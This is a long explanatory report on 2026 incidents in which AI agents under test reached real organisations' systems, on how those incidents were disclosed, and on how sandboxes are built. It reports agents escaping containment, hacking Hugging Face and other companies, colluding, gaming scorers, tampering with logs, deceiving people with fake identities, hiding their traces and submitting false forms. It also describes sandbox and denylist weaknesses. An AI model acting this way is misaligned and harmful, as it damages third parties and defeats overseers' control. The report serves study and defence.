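# Disclosure rules for AI agents that reach other organisations' systems, and secure environments for testing agents

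## What are evaluation environments, and what does disclosure mean here?

During an internal test, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, asked an unreleased model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. The copy failed to load, or the model closed it by accident, and the model then submitted the form on the government's real website, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

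Events like this one raise two practical problems. First, a company that tests AI agents needs a place to run them where they cannot reach other organisations' computers. Engineers call this an evaluation environment. Second, when an agent reaches those computers anyway, somebody has to decide whom to tell and how soon. Telling them is called disclosure, a term that covers several separate acts.

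### Agents and the places where they run

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it take actions towards a goal, such as running code, opening web pages or filling in forms. The model on its own only produces text. The surrounding software, called a scaffold or harness, carries out the commands in that text and returns the results to the model, which produces the next command. This loop runs until the agent finishes the task or something stops it, often with nobody watching the individual steps.

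An evaluation is a test of what a model can or will do, often run before release. Some evaluations test ability, such as whether a model can break into a network, and others test conduct, such as whether it will make things up to finish a task. Developers run many evaluations themselves and leave others to outside specialists. Google advises developers that these specialists can design their own tests and put the model under stress.

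The evaluation environment is everything the agent works in during the test: machines, network, tools, simulated targets, written instructions and monitors. A training environment has much the same parts, but the developer uses its results to change the model. The model attempts a task, software scores the attempt, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A mistake therefore matters more in training than in an evaluation, because the adjustment can strengthen the habit that produced it.

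Inside the environment there is usually a sandbox, an isolated part meant to stop the agent's actions from affecting anything outside it. For a hacking test, the sandbox might hold a few virtual machines set up to look like a company's network, with no connection to the internet. Other tests give the agent internet access. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) reproduces a passage in which Anthropic distinguishes cybersecurity evaluations, where it meant to disable internet access, from tests of real-world tasks, where it deliberately left access on. A model with a working browser can reach systems it shouldn't without escaping a sandbox, which seems to be what happened with the practice form.

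Containment is the broader term for all the technical and organisational measures that keep an agent's effects within the intended bounds. It includes a rule that blocks egress (network traffic leaving the environment) and an agreement about which of two companies checks that the rule works. The organisational measures are easy to neglect. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner left an evaluation environment connected to the internet.

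The operator is the organisation running the agent, which may not be the developer. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, was the operator when it tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI. During the tests, an agent used fake identities to approach real people (Citizen Digital, *How AI model used fake identities to target real people*). The institute had left internet access open and disabled certain safety features.

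Developers commonly disable a model's safeguards for testing. A released model normally refuses dangerous requests, and separate filters check what goes in and what comes out. With these safeguards on, a test of hacking skill largely measures the refusals and filters, and reveals little about what the model could do for somebody who found a way around them. When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025, each relaxed some of its filters for the other because, as Anthropic explained, the filters would have interfered with completing the tests. An agent under test may therefore be less restrained than any version the public can use, and the environment has to supply the missing restraint.

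### Control incidents and near misses

On 16 October 2026, three US agencies published official terms for these events in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). The agencies were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards, the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA has said that the guidance particularly concerns unreleased agents "with reduced safeguards", according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. US federal documents now use "super intelligence", or SI, instead of AI under an executive order of 29 September 2026; the new term covers the same technologies, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*.

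NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as an event in which one or more agents take significant actions that nobody instructed, and so breach limits that the operator set, explicitly or implicitly, to define the task or preserve human oversight. The event can happen during development, evaluation or ordinary use, and it counts whether or not it affects anyone outside. For example, an agent that switched off its own monitor inside a sealed sandbox would have caused a control incident, even though no outsider could notice it.

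The word "implicitly" matters because it extends the agencies' definition beyond written prohibitions. In July 2026 another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was producing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a page about an unsolved murder and sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip. Its instructions barred it from logging in or sharing personal information but, Search Engine Journal reports, not from submitting forms. If only written prohibitions counted, Anthropic could say that the model had broken no rule. Under the agencies' definition, the better question is whether any sensible reader of the task would have thought it included sending false evidence to detectives.

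"Significant" is harder to define. The agencies list severity scores as future work and advise each organisation to set its own criteria in the meantime. Two operators could therefore disagree about whether the same stray form submission is significant, which is tolerable in voluntary guidance but would be awkward in a law.

The agencies define a near miss as an event that did not become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. For example, an operator might find after a test that the sandbox had an open route to the internet, which the agent never used but the next agent might. A failed attempt may be a control incident rather than a near miss. The British institute's agent sent emails to persuade somebody to approve a piece of code, but the person refused and the institute found no resulting harm. That would probably still be a control incident under the American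 definition, which depends on whether the agent breached the operator's limits, because the agent had already done so when it deceived a real person.

### Source and target

The US statutory definition of a cybersecurity incident covers events that jeopardise, without lawful authority, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system. It also covers violations of law or of security and acceptable-use policies. NIST, NSA and CISA distinguish cybersecurity incidents, in which a system or its information is the target, from control incidents, in which the AI system is the source.

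A thief who logs in to a hospital's server with a stolen password causes a cybersecurity incident that involves no AI. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, uses the practice form as an example of the opposite, an AI incident without a cybersecurity incident. He identifies it with 20 incomplete visa applications that reached the US State Department, though Anthropic has not named the agency. Nobody had hacked the model, and the department said its systems were never compromised, but the agent had crossed from a rehearsal into a live government process. The agencies also give examples less closely tied to computing, such as an agent moving physical machinery or making a payment without authority.

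Both kinds can occur at once. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had reached the internet from test environments and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Each organisation was the target of a cybersecurity incident, and an AI system was the source.

The models' actions can count as control incidents even though the test told them to attack computers. The instruction concerned simulated targets, and the agencies expressly list exploiting a misconfiguration that humans introduced as a possible control incident. Anthropic's later findings also weaken the excuse of an honest mistake. Its investigators found that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and that it was willing to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task.

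The boundary is less clear in the visa case. White House officials called the events that Anthropic disclosed in October "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems", in a statement quoted in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. If sending a false form through a public website violates an acceptable-use policy, the statute might still cover it, even though no one broke in. The distinction between source and target helps sort causes, but it does not settle which laws apply.

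### Why prompt injection falls outside

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone plants instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page or an email, so that the agent follows the attacker instead of its operator. NIST, NSA and CISA count the resulting actions as instructed, even though the instructions came from the wrong party, and therefore do not treat those actions as the primary cause of a control incident. They apply the same rule when someone has deliberately built a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, into the model. Frances Green, a lawyer writing in the National Law Review, reduces the test to whether the agent itself departed from its mandate.

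Separating the two kinds of incident makes practical sense because they need different repairs. After a successful injection, the operator has to look for the attacker and close the path by which hostile text reached the agent, which is familiar work for a security team. When an agent crosses a limit unprompted, the likely fault is in its training, instructions or containment. If both kinds are reported together, it becomes hard to tell how often agents cross limits unprompted. The distinction also predates the guidance. In slides for NIST, In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that works with US intelligence agencies, refers to a 2021 white paper that divided AI incidents into unintentional ones, such as unauthorised decisions, and intentional ones, such as backdoors and poisoned data.

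An organisation whose systems were affected may see less merit in the exclusion. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga calls it a blind spot in guidance he thinks is written from the laboratory's point of view. He has a commercial interest in selling security services, but the complaint has substance. A company whose records an agent has altered faces the same repairs whoever prompted the agent, and may be unable to tell who did when it finds the damage. However, cybersecurity rules that already cover injection attacks would still apply, so a gap would open only if legislators copied the definition into a statute as the sole trigger for notifying victims.

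### Three acts under one word

"Disclosure" can mean notifying the affected third party, reporting to a government body, or publishing to everyone. NIST, NSA and CISA treat each as a separate practice. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic did all three in October 2026 by notifying each government agency involved, briefing the White House and publishing a report.

Notifying an affected party lets it search its logs, repair whatever weakness the agent used, and remove false records before anyone relies on them. Giving notice is not an admission of a breach. Global News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* reports that OpenAI has been notifying organisations during a review of its own agents. OpenAI says there that a notice does not mean a security incident took place and may concern a design issue the recipient would want to fix.

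A government body that receives reports from every developer can see whether the same failure keeps recurring, which no single victim can do. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, separates this formal reporting of a qualifying event from information sharing, the continuous exchange of safety knowledge among companies, researchers and governments. The visa applications somewhat blur the line between notifying a victim and reporting to government, because the State Department was both the affected party and part of the government. Telling the department about its own forms was still a notice to a victim, while telling the White House was closer to a report.

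Publication reaches people the operator did not know to notify, but it usually gives less detail than direct notification. In its October report, Anthropic withheld the names of the outside organisations, some of which had asked it to. An affected party can also publish information itself, as the Philadelphia police did.

The three agencies' guidance is voluntary. Any binding duties come from legislation, such as the EU AI Act and the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force has declared notification "not optional" but, as PJ Media observes, has specified no penalties.

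### From event to publication

Complaints about late disclosure often treat several delays as one: from the event to its detection, from detection to notice, and from notice to publication. Hoefer also finds at least three different intervals in the Philadelphia case, where the dates are unusually complete. The model submitted the tip on 18 July. Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police nine days after that, on 7 October. It published its report on 9 October.

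The police called the delay in "detecting and reporting" the tip unacceptable. Of the 81 days before the police heard anything, 72 passed before the tip was detected. Anthropic had begun reviewing transcripts in July, but it started with cybersecurity evaluations and only afterwards widened the search to tests in which it had left internet access on. A legal deadline that started at detection would have applied only to the last nine days. To shorten the other 72, an operator has to watch its agents more closely or read its records sooner.

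Someone other than the operator may detect an agent's activity. Global News reports that Transluce, an AI research laboratory, found traces on the open web of agents that appeared to come from OpenAI, including a failed attempt to hack a US Department of Education website, and took its findings to OpenAI. In such cases, the time of detection depends on whose knowledge counts.

Publishing soon after giving notice may expose a weakness before its owner has repaired it, but a long delay keeps other organisations from checking whether the same thing has happened to them. In Philadelphia, where the police found no sign of access to their systems, a two-day gap between notice and publication did no evident harm.

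When only the total time from breach to disclosure is known, it is hard to tell who caused the delay and at which stage. TechRadar reports that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after one of its agents breached a government portal there. That figure alone does not show how much of the time passed before OpenAI noticed the breach.

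## What happened when AI agents reached other organisations' systems?

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had contained the attack and reported it to law enforcement, but did not know whose agent was responsible. Five days later OpenAI said that the agents were its own, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute made further disclosures over the next three months.

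Containment failed for different reasons. OpenAI's agents escaped through a software flaw, while Anthropic's used a connection that people had left open by mistake. The British institute had given its agents internet access on purpose. Other agents had permission to use the web for ordinary tasks but strayed from those tasks. Most of the detailed accounts come from the organisations that ran the agents, so outsiders can check only parts of those accounts.

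### A flaw in the software

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures whether a model can find and exploit security weaknesses. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, two models took part in the intrusion. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual filters. The other, a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, drove most of the activity. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. The sandboxes had no direct route to the internet, so OpenAI gave the agents the software packages they needed through an internal copy of Artifactory, a package store made by JFrog. Agents found previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, and from 8 July they used it to reach the internet.

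The agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold material related to their tasks. They found login credentials that its users had left exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July, they used these and weaknesses in Hugging Face's own systems to run code on 41 of the server processes that handle its datasets. They also downloaded four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from one compromised process to administrative access across several groups of machines.

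From 9 to 13 July the agents also kept credentials and tools in someone's account on another company's storage service, using a login that had already leaked. They broke into an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company, and launched part of the attack from there. Modal says the agents did not compromise its own platform. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* records that OpenAI later updated its public description of the incident to include limited use of four accounts on outside services. An operator can easily overlook these account holders because they were never the target, but they also need to change their passwords and check what the agents left behind.

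METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated why the agents behaved as they did. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) draws on a total of six days' work at OpenAI's offices. It states that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to its conclusions. In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that there were about 1,200 agents. Each should have been alone in its sandbox, but between 7 and 13 July they communicated through an improvised message board. Within four hours they had worked out a universal way to cheat on ExploitGym. They then spent days trying to make the scoring software accept the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. According to a secondary account, noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR counted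 more than 70,000 messages and 700 agents that took part in the attack.

Accounts differ on what the agents were trying to do at Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) describes them as looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's datasets. According to noze, METR concluded that they were trying to understand how the scorer worked. METR's version deserves more weight because its investigators examined the agents' transcripts, the step-by-step records of what each agent wrote and did, although noze reports that 7% of the transcripts examined were spoofed. In both accounts, the agents were trying to get a better test result, and they harmed a company that was not involved in the test.

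Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed several earlier warnings. By 26 May agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, and around then an internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert that responders traced to ExploitGym, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. After an outage on 4 July, responders found that somebody or something had taken administrator-level control of Artifactory. OpenAI took it offline and told JFrog about the flaw on 6 July. It resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again the next day.

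For several days in July, the two companies investigated the same attack without knowing it. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert about activity inside OpenAI's network led its staff to files in which agents had stored Hugging Face credentials. When OpenAI asked about these on 20 July, Hugging Face said it had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack.

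### A connection left open by mistake

On 23 July, prompted by OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 cybersecurity test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. By the next day it had found six runs in which a model had broken into real organisations' systems. The six runs made up three incidents, all in environments that Irregular, an outside evaluation company, had built. The machines had a live internet connection that neither company knew about, so Claude did not have to break out of the test environments. The prompts stated that the model had no internet access, and they did not specify which systems it could attack.

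In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company but had trouble reaching it, so it attacked a real company that had a website under the same name. In all four runs, the model eventually recognised that the target was real but did not stop. In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems. In the remaining incident, an internal research model compromised a company's web application, then concluded that its target was real and stopped.

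Anthropic has since changed its explanation. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (making models act as their developers intend), and pointed out that Claude had repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. In its later assessment, Anthropic says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said. Its investigators had rerun Mythos 5 from chosen points in the transcript, editing the evidence it saw. Stronger hints that the environment was real made little difference to what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence became unambiguous. In most of the similar reruns of the research model, it continued the attack, which suggests that its original decision to stop may have been lucky.

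Unlike the July account, the later assessment also reports that Opus 4.7 deleted records belonging to the company it attacked. Anthropic says its desire to publish quickly limited its first analysis. The attacked company would presumably have wanted to know about the deletion early, even if the explanation of the model's reasoning had to wait.

In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set of runs with internet access that its first scan had not covered. These runs included a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. It found no other cases as severe.

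According to Digital Trends, OpenAI has disclosed a similar case, in which an outside laboratory mistakenly gave an OpenAI model live internet access and the model hacked a real website. TechRadar reports that Google's Gemini breached three companies in May 2026 and that Google took roughly four months to confirm it. CNN's *Rogue OpenAI agents targeted three separate US government websites* mentions Meta among the companies that have reported rogue agents. Neither report gives a cause, so it is unclear whether the Google and Meta cases resemble the ones at Irregular.

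### Internet access given on purpose

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times, using seven models. It left internet access open to measure what the models could do under conditions like those of a capable human attacker. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. UK AISI's *Incident Report* attributes 17 of the actions to Claude Mythos 5, in 9 of its 43 runs, and two to GPT-5.6 Sol, in 1 of its 35 runs.

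Those figures are not a fair comparison of the two models, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent. That agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and followed the instructions, so the runs were not independent. In some runs, an error in the prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the intended limits. But agents misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the error does not explain all of the misbehaviour.

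In the most serious case, the agent used fake identities to try to get malicious code approved for a public open-source project. When somebody challenged it in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under another identity. The maintainer refused the code, and a suspicious member of the public opened it only in an isolated environment. The institute concedes that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided, and that this depended on human vigilance.

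The institute's general security monitoring detected unusual outgoing data on 28 July, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. Nobody had set up live monitoring of the evaluation. According to the institute, the agents had been misbehaving since 25 July, although the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1633* gives the start date as 26 July. Before publishing, the institute told GitHub, the website where the agents had been active, and worked with it to notify the users the agents had contacted. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) covered the disclosure on 4 August.

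### Ordinary tasks that strayed

Some agents reached outside systems while doing work unrelated to hacking. Mint's *OpenAI agents hacked US government websites* reports that the agents' activity on US government sites came from training runs in which OpenAI gave its models questions they could often answer from government websites. One agent found login credentials on the open web and used them to obtain data from the Census Bureau. Others copied public data from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and posted it elsewhere. OpenAI accepts that the agent should not have used the credentials but says the data was not sensitive, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI's AI agents crossed the line on US government websites*. The SEC said that nobody had accessed non-public information.

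These cases are minor compared with the attack on Hugging Face. But a researcher at ImportGenius, a trade data company, told Mint that the traces sometimes show models creating fake email addresses and claiming not to be bots. A website owner who relies on email or bot checks has reason to want to know about this, even if all the data was public.

OpenAI's review also found a breach in Australia, which CNN describes as the first known case of AI hacking a government network. TechRadar names the target as the Medicare portal of Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's public health insurance payments, while CNN refers to the national healthcare database and Mint to a government-services website. The amount of information exposed could differ greatly depending on which description is accurate. Services Australia was still conducting a forensic investigation in late September.

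DT Next's *OpenAI’s Systems Meddled With US Government Sites After Going Rogue* dates the breach to June, and CNN reports that OpenAI learned of it only in August. If both are right, at least 32 of the 84 days between the breach and OpenAI's notice to Australia passed before the company knew, so it gave notice at most 52 days after learning of the breach. The August date is less certain, because CNN gives it just after mentioning two Australian websites.

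Reports conflict on when an Anthropic AI agent submitted 20 US visa applications. A State Department official said that 19 arrived in August 2025 and one in May 2026, according to PJ Media. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* also puts the single application in May 2026, but dates the other 19 to August 2026. The department heard about the batch of 19 on 8 October 2026, which was more than 13 months after it arrived by the official's dates and five to ten weeks after by HuffPost Greece's. The official's version is more credible because it comes from the department that received the forms.

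The website's filter marked the false tip to the Philadelphia police as spam. Police found it in their tip records only after Anthropic had told them about it, according to *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026). Anthropic described its October cases as having "minimal real-world impact", as quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. That seems a fair description of the outcome, but in Philadelphia the tip did little damage because the filter caught it.

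Anthropic attributes most of the October cases to persistence, meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. The practice form fits that description, but the police tip fits less well because Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone. Amar Ujala's *एआई एजेंट की खतरनाक करतूत* reports another October case, in which a Claude model used a weakness in a university's website to download data.

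After Anthropic found the tip, it ended the automated test that had produced it and added a validation step for future tests, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. Anthropic has also cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its safeguards and monitoring reliably catch such behaviour.

### The dates side by side

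The intervals below run from the first known action in each case. Where a source gives only the month, the interval is a range that allows for any day in that month.

| Case | Action | Operator's detection | Notice to affected party | Publication | Who found it | Days from action to notice | Days from action to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | Alert 19 July; link to Hugging Face 20 July | 20 July | Hugging Face 16 July; OpenAI 21 July | Hugging Face found the attack; OpenAI found the source | 9 | 5 by Hugging Face; 10 by OpenAI |
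| Claude models, three incidents at Irregular | Earliest in April 2026 | 24 July | 27 July; one organisation still not reached on 30 July | 30 July | Anthropic | 88–117 | 91–120 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, fourth incident | January 2026 | August 2026 | Unknown; before publication | 31 August or later | Anthropic | Unknown | At least 212 |
| Gemini at three companies | May 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | About four months later | Unknown | Unknown | About 120 |
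| UK institute's agents | 25–28 July 2026 (26 July in the AI Incident Database) | 28 July | Unknown; GitHub before publication | 4 August | The institute | Unknown | 10 |
| OpenAI agent at the Medicare portal | June 2026 | August 2026 | 84 days after the breach | 23 September, by Australia's prime minister | OpenAI | 84 | 85–114 |
| OpenAI agents at US government sites | Summer 2026 | Unknown | In the weeks before 25 September | 25 September | Transluce and OpenAI | Unknown | Unknown |
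| Claude and the visa forms | 19 in August 2025, 1 in May 2026 (May and August 2026 in HuffPost Greece) | Unknown | 8 October 2026 | 9 October 2026 | Anthropic | 403–433 for the 19 forms | 404–434 for the 19 forms |
| Claude and the Philadelphia tip | 18 July 2026 | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October | Anthropic | 81 | 83 |

In the two cases where an alert went off during or soon after the agents' activity, the operators published within ten days. Where an operator found the case later by reviewing its records, publication took at least 83 days. In the Irregular incidents, nearly all of the delay came before detection. Anthropic gave notice three days after finding them and published three days after that.

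Without a detection date for the visa forms, it is unclear how quickly Anthropic told the State Department about them. Amar Ujala reports that Anthropic found the problem in a July audit, but Anthropic's own statement says only that its review began in July. The delay was more than two months if Anthropic found the forms in July, but very short if it found them in early October.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company was slower to disclose than it would have liked. He said OpenAI was ranking cases by severity and trying to balance transparency against the need to understand what had happened. Ranking by severity is a reasonable way to order a long investigation, but it leaves the operator to judge how severe an event was for another organisation.

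Hugging Face is the only affected organisation in the table that clearly discovered the intrusion itself. The two companies that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything, and neither had the Philadelphia police. The open-source maintainer caught the malicious code but could not have known that it came from a government test in Britain.

### Manifold's ledger

The largest published set of figures on disclosure delays comes from Manifold Security. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that, as of 30 October, the company had listed 59 publicly reported incidents from July 2025 to September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. The median time from the first action to disclosure was 70 days. The root cause was fully disclosed in 24% of incidents, and the exact model and version in 12%.

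Manifold compiled the ledger from public reports, and IT Brew says little about how the company chose them or what it counted as a full disclosure. Manifold sells security products for AI agents, so it gains when customers worry about rogue agents (SiliconANGLE, *Manifest platform from Manifold targets AI agent supply chain security gaps*, 2026). The figures may still be right, and the 70 days are at least of the same order of magnitude as the intervals in the table, which come from other sources.

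The median probably understates the true delay. The ledger includes an incident only after someone reports it, so an action on 1 September could appear by 30 October only if it was disclosed within 59 days. September incidents disclosed after 30 October were still missing on that date, and incidents that nobody discloses will never appear.

Other counts differ. The co-founder of Mitiga, another security vendor, says in TechRadar that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 accounts between July and October, but his own tally of laboratory reports and documented instances is more than 80. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. The counts cover different periods and use different definitions, and one investigation can count as one entry or a dozen depending on how the compiler divides it.

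### A research finding or a security incident

Counts like these also depend on what an operator calls an incident. OpenAI reportedly said it did not disclose one episode because it had classed it as a research finding rather than a security incident. The distinction has some basis, since developers run tests to find bad behaviour, and much of what they find never affects anyone outside the company. Treating every odd transcript as a security emergency would make the serious cases harder to notice.

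Labelling an event a research finding rather than a security incident changes who handles it. Security responders contain an incident and work out whose systems it touched, but people who want to understand the model may have no reason to ask who else needs to know. If the agent used somebody else's account or server, the owner has the same need to be told under either label, whether or not a law requires it.

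Both labels could fit one event in OpenAI's technical report, whichever one the company used at the time. On 26 May, agents on an unrelated research task found six exposed access tokens belonging to Hugging Face users. They used the tokens to create a repository there and set up a relay for web traffic. Researchers could learn from the event how agents behave when they lack the access they are seeking, but it was also unauthorised use of the users' accounts. OpenAI has no evidence connecting the event with the July attack. The report described the event 92 days after it happened.

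OpenAI told the Commerce Department and the SEC about the events involving US government sites, although it maintained that none of them was a breach. This suggests that a company can disclose such events without first settling whether they were breaches.

### Cases that nobody has counted

These disclosures are not enough to work out how often agents cross their limits. Anthropic's July review found 6 affected runs among 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. The British institute found 10 among 122, or about 1 in 12. The rates differ so widely because Anthropic's total covers every cybersecurity run in which it thought Claude could have obtained internet access, while the institute's covers runs of one difficult challenge in which every agent had that access. In both cases the developers' usual filters were off, and the institute says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

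To measure the behaviour under more controlled conditions, Anthropic simulated the situation that led Mythos 5 to publish its package. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates apply to models already in a badly configured test with no permitted solution, which is rare. Anthropic is also cautious about the newer models' results because those models took harmful actions only after saying that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in this case.

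Some cases have surely gone unnoticed. Anthropic's first scan missed a break-in, and most of the affected organisations did not know that anything had happened until somebody told them. Transluce, the research laboratory that traced OpenAI's agents from what they left on the open web, found signs of rogue agents going back to at least March 2026. It also found suspicious activity involving websites of the US Navy, the Justice Department and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which it could not attribute to OpenAI. Those events may have had victims, but their operator is unknown, so nobody is in a position to give notice of them.

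After the first two company disclosures, in July, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that they did not establish an industry pattern. Later cases make it hard to argue that only one or two companies have the problem, but they still do not show how common it is. It is even harder to count how often agents find an open connection and leave it alone, because their operators then have nothing to disclose. No developer in these cases has published a figure for this.

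## How is an evaluation environment built to contain an agent?

OpenAI's agents got out through one flawed package store, and the Claude models at Irregular used a connection that nobody knew was open. Engineers try to prevent this by building containment in layers, so an agent that gets past one still meets another. The layers help only if they fail independently, meaning that one mistake can't disable two of them.

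The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) released a set of tools for building sandboxes on 7 August 2025. According to AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, the accompanying protocol classifies isolation along three axes. Tooling concerns which tools an agent may use and whether it can run code. Host isolation concerns whether the agent can break out of the sandbox into the computer running it, and network isolation concerns which other systems it can reach. In a hacking test, the agent needs to run almost any code, so restricting its tools achieves little, and host and network isolation have to provide most of the containment.

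NIST, NSA and CISA address similar issues in the first of their ten practices, on technical controls. They advise operators to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities. The practice does not name a type of sandbox, so each operator has to choose one.

### Where the test software runs

The AISI toolkit works with Inspect, AISI's open-source program for running evaluations. Inspect runs outside the sandbox, sends the model's commands into it and collects the output. The agent's code therefore does not need to run on the machine that holds the test's answers or the key for using the model.

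The separation is not complete. Inspect has to read output that the agent can influence, and AISI expects that agents may in future use that output to try to attack Inspect itself. Tools can also let an agent act outside the sandbox without any attack. According to AISI's *Sandboxing*, the current documentation for Inspect, a tool's work runs in the sandbox only if the tool explicitly sends it there. For example, an agent with Inspect's web search tool can still reach the web when the sandbox has no network connection.

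Some operators restrict an agent with a denylist, which names the commands it may not run. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes a study of 1,709 real denylists from GitHub. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of them were fragile, depending on the kind of bypass the researchers tried. An agent can usually achieve the same effect with a different command, so it is hard to make a denylist complete.

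Written instructions are weaker still, although an agent needs them. The three American agencies recommend telling the agent clearly what the task includes and which limits apply, which the prompts at Irregular did not do. An instruction only influences the model's behaviour, and text the model reads later can override it.

### Why sharing a kernel matters

The kernel is the core of an operating system. An ordinary program cannot use the disk, the network or another program's memory directly. It has to send the kernel a request, called a system call, which the kernel allows or refuses.

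In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) recommend treating the language model like an untrusted user of an operating system, with separate software deciding what the model may do. All four popular agent programs they examined enforced limits on file access at the same privilege level as the part that processes incoming text, so an attacker who takes over that part may also be able to switch off the limits. An operating system's kernel avoids this by running with privileges that ordinary programs lack.

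However, a program that exploits a flaw in the kernel may gain those powers and escape the kernel's rules. If the sandbox and the host computer share a kernel, the agent may be able to take over the host and every other sandbox on it.

Kernels have many flaws because they contain so much code. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) counted about 3,500 published flaws in the Linux kernel over 24 months, compared with 11 in the five sandbox engines it studied. Only some of the 3,500 would help an agent escape, but an operator that shares the kernel has to keep up with all of them.

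### From process limits to separate hardware

The simplest sandbox runs the agent's commands as ordinary processes and has the kernel restrict them. The operator can cap their memory and processor time, block system calls they do not need, and run them under an account without administrator privileges. These limits stop a runaway program from exhausting the machine, but the agent still runs on the host's kernel and can often see the host's files.

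Containers add their own view of files, processes and network connections, so the inside looks like a separate computer. This stops the agent from browsing the host's files or interfering with other containers. Containers start quickly and use little memory, which matters to a developer running a hundred thousand tests. However, they share the host's kernel, and capable models can find and exploit known kinds of container weakness, according to research that Rashidi surveys. AISI also warns operators not to rely on denying the agent administrator powers inside the container, because a capable model may obtain them.

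A user-space kernel is an ordinary program that imitates a kernel. It handles most of the agent's system calls itself and passes only a few to the real kernel. A filter limits gVisor, the best-known example, to 84 of the host's system calls, while the container product that Andronchik and Lokhmakov tested exposed more than 400. The agent therefore cannot reach most flaws in the host's kernel. The user-space kernel can have flaws of its own, and some software will not run on it because it lacks functions that a real kernel has.

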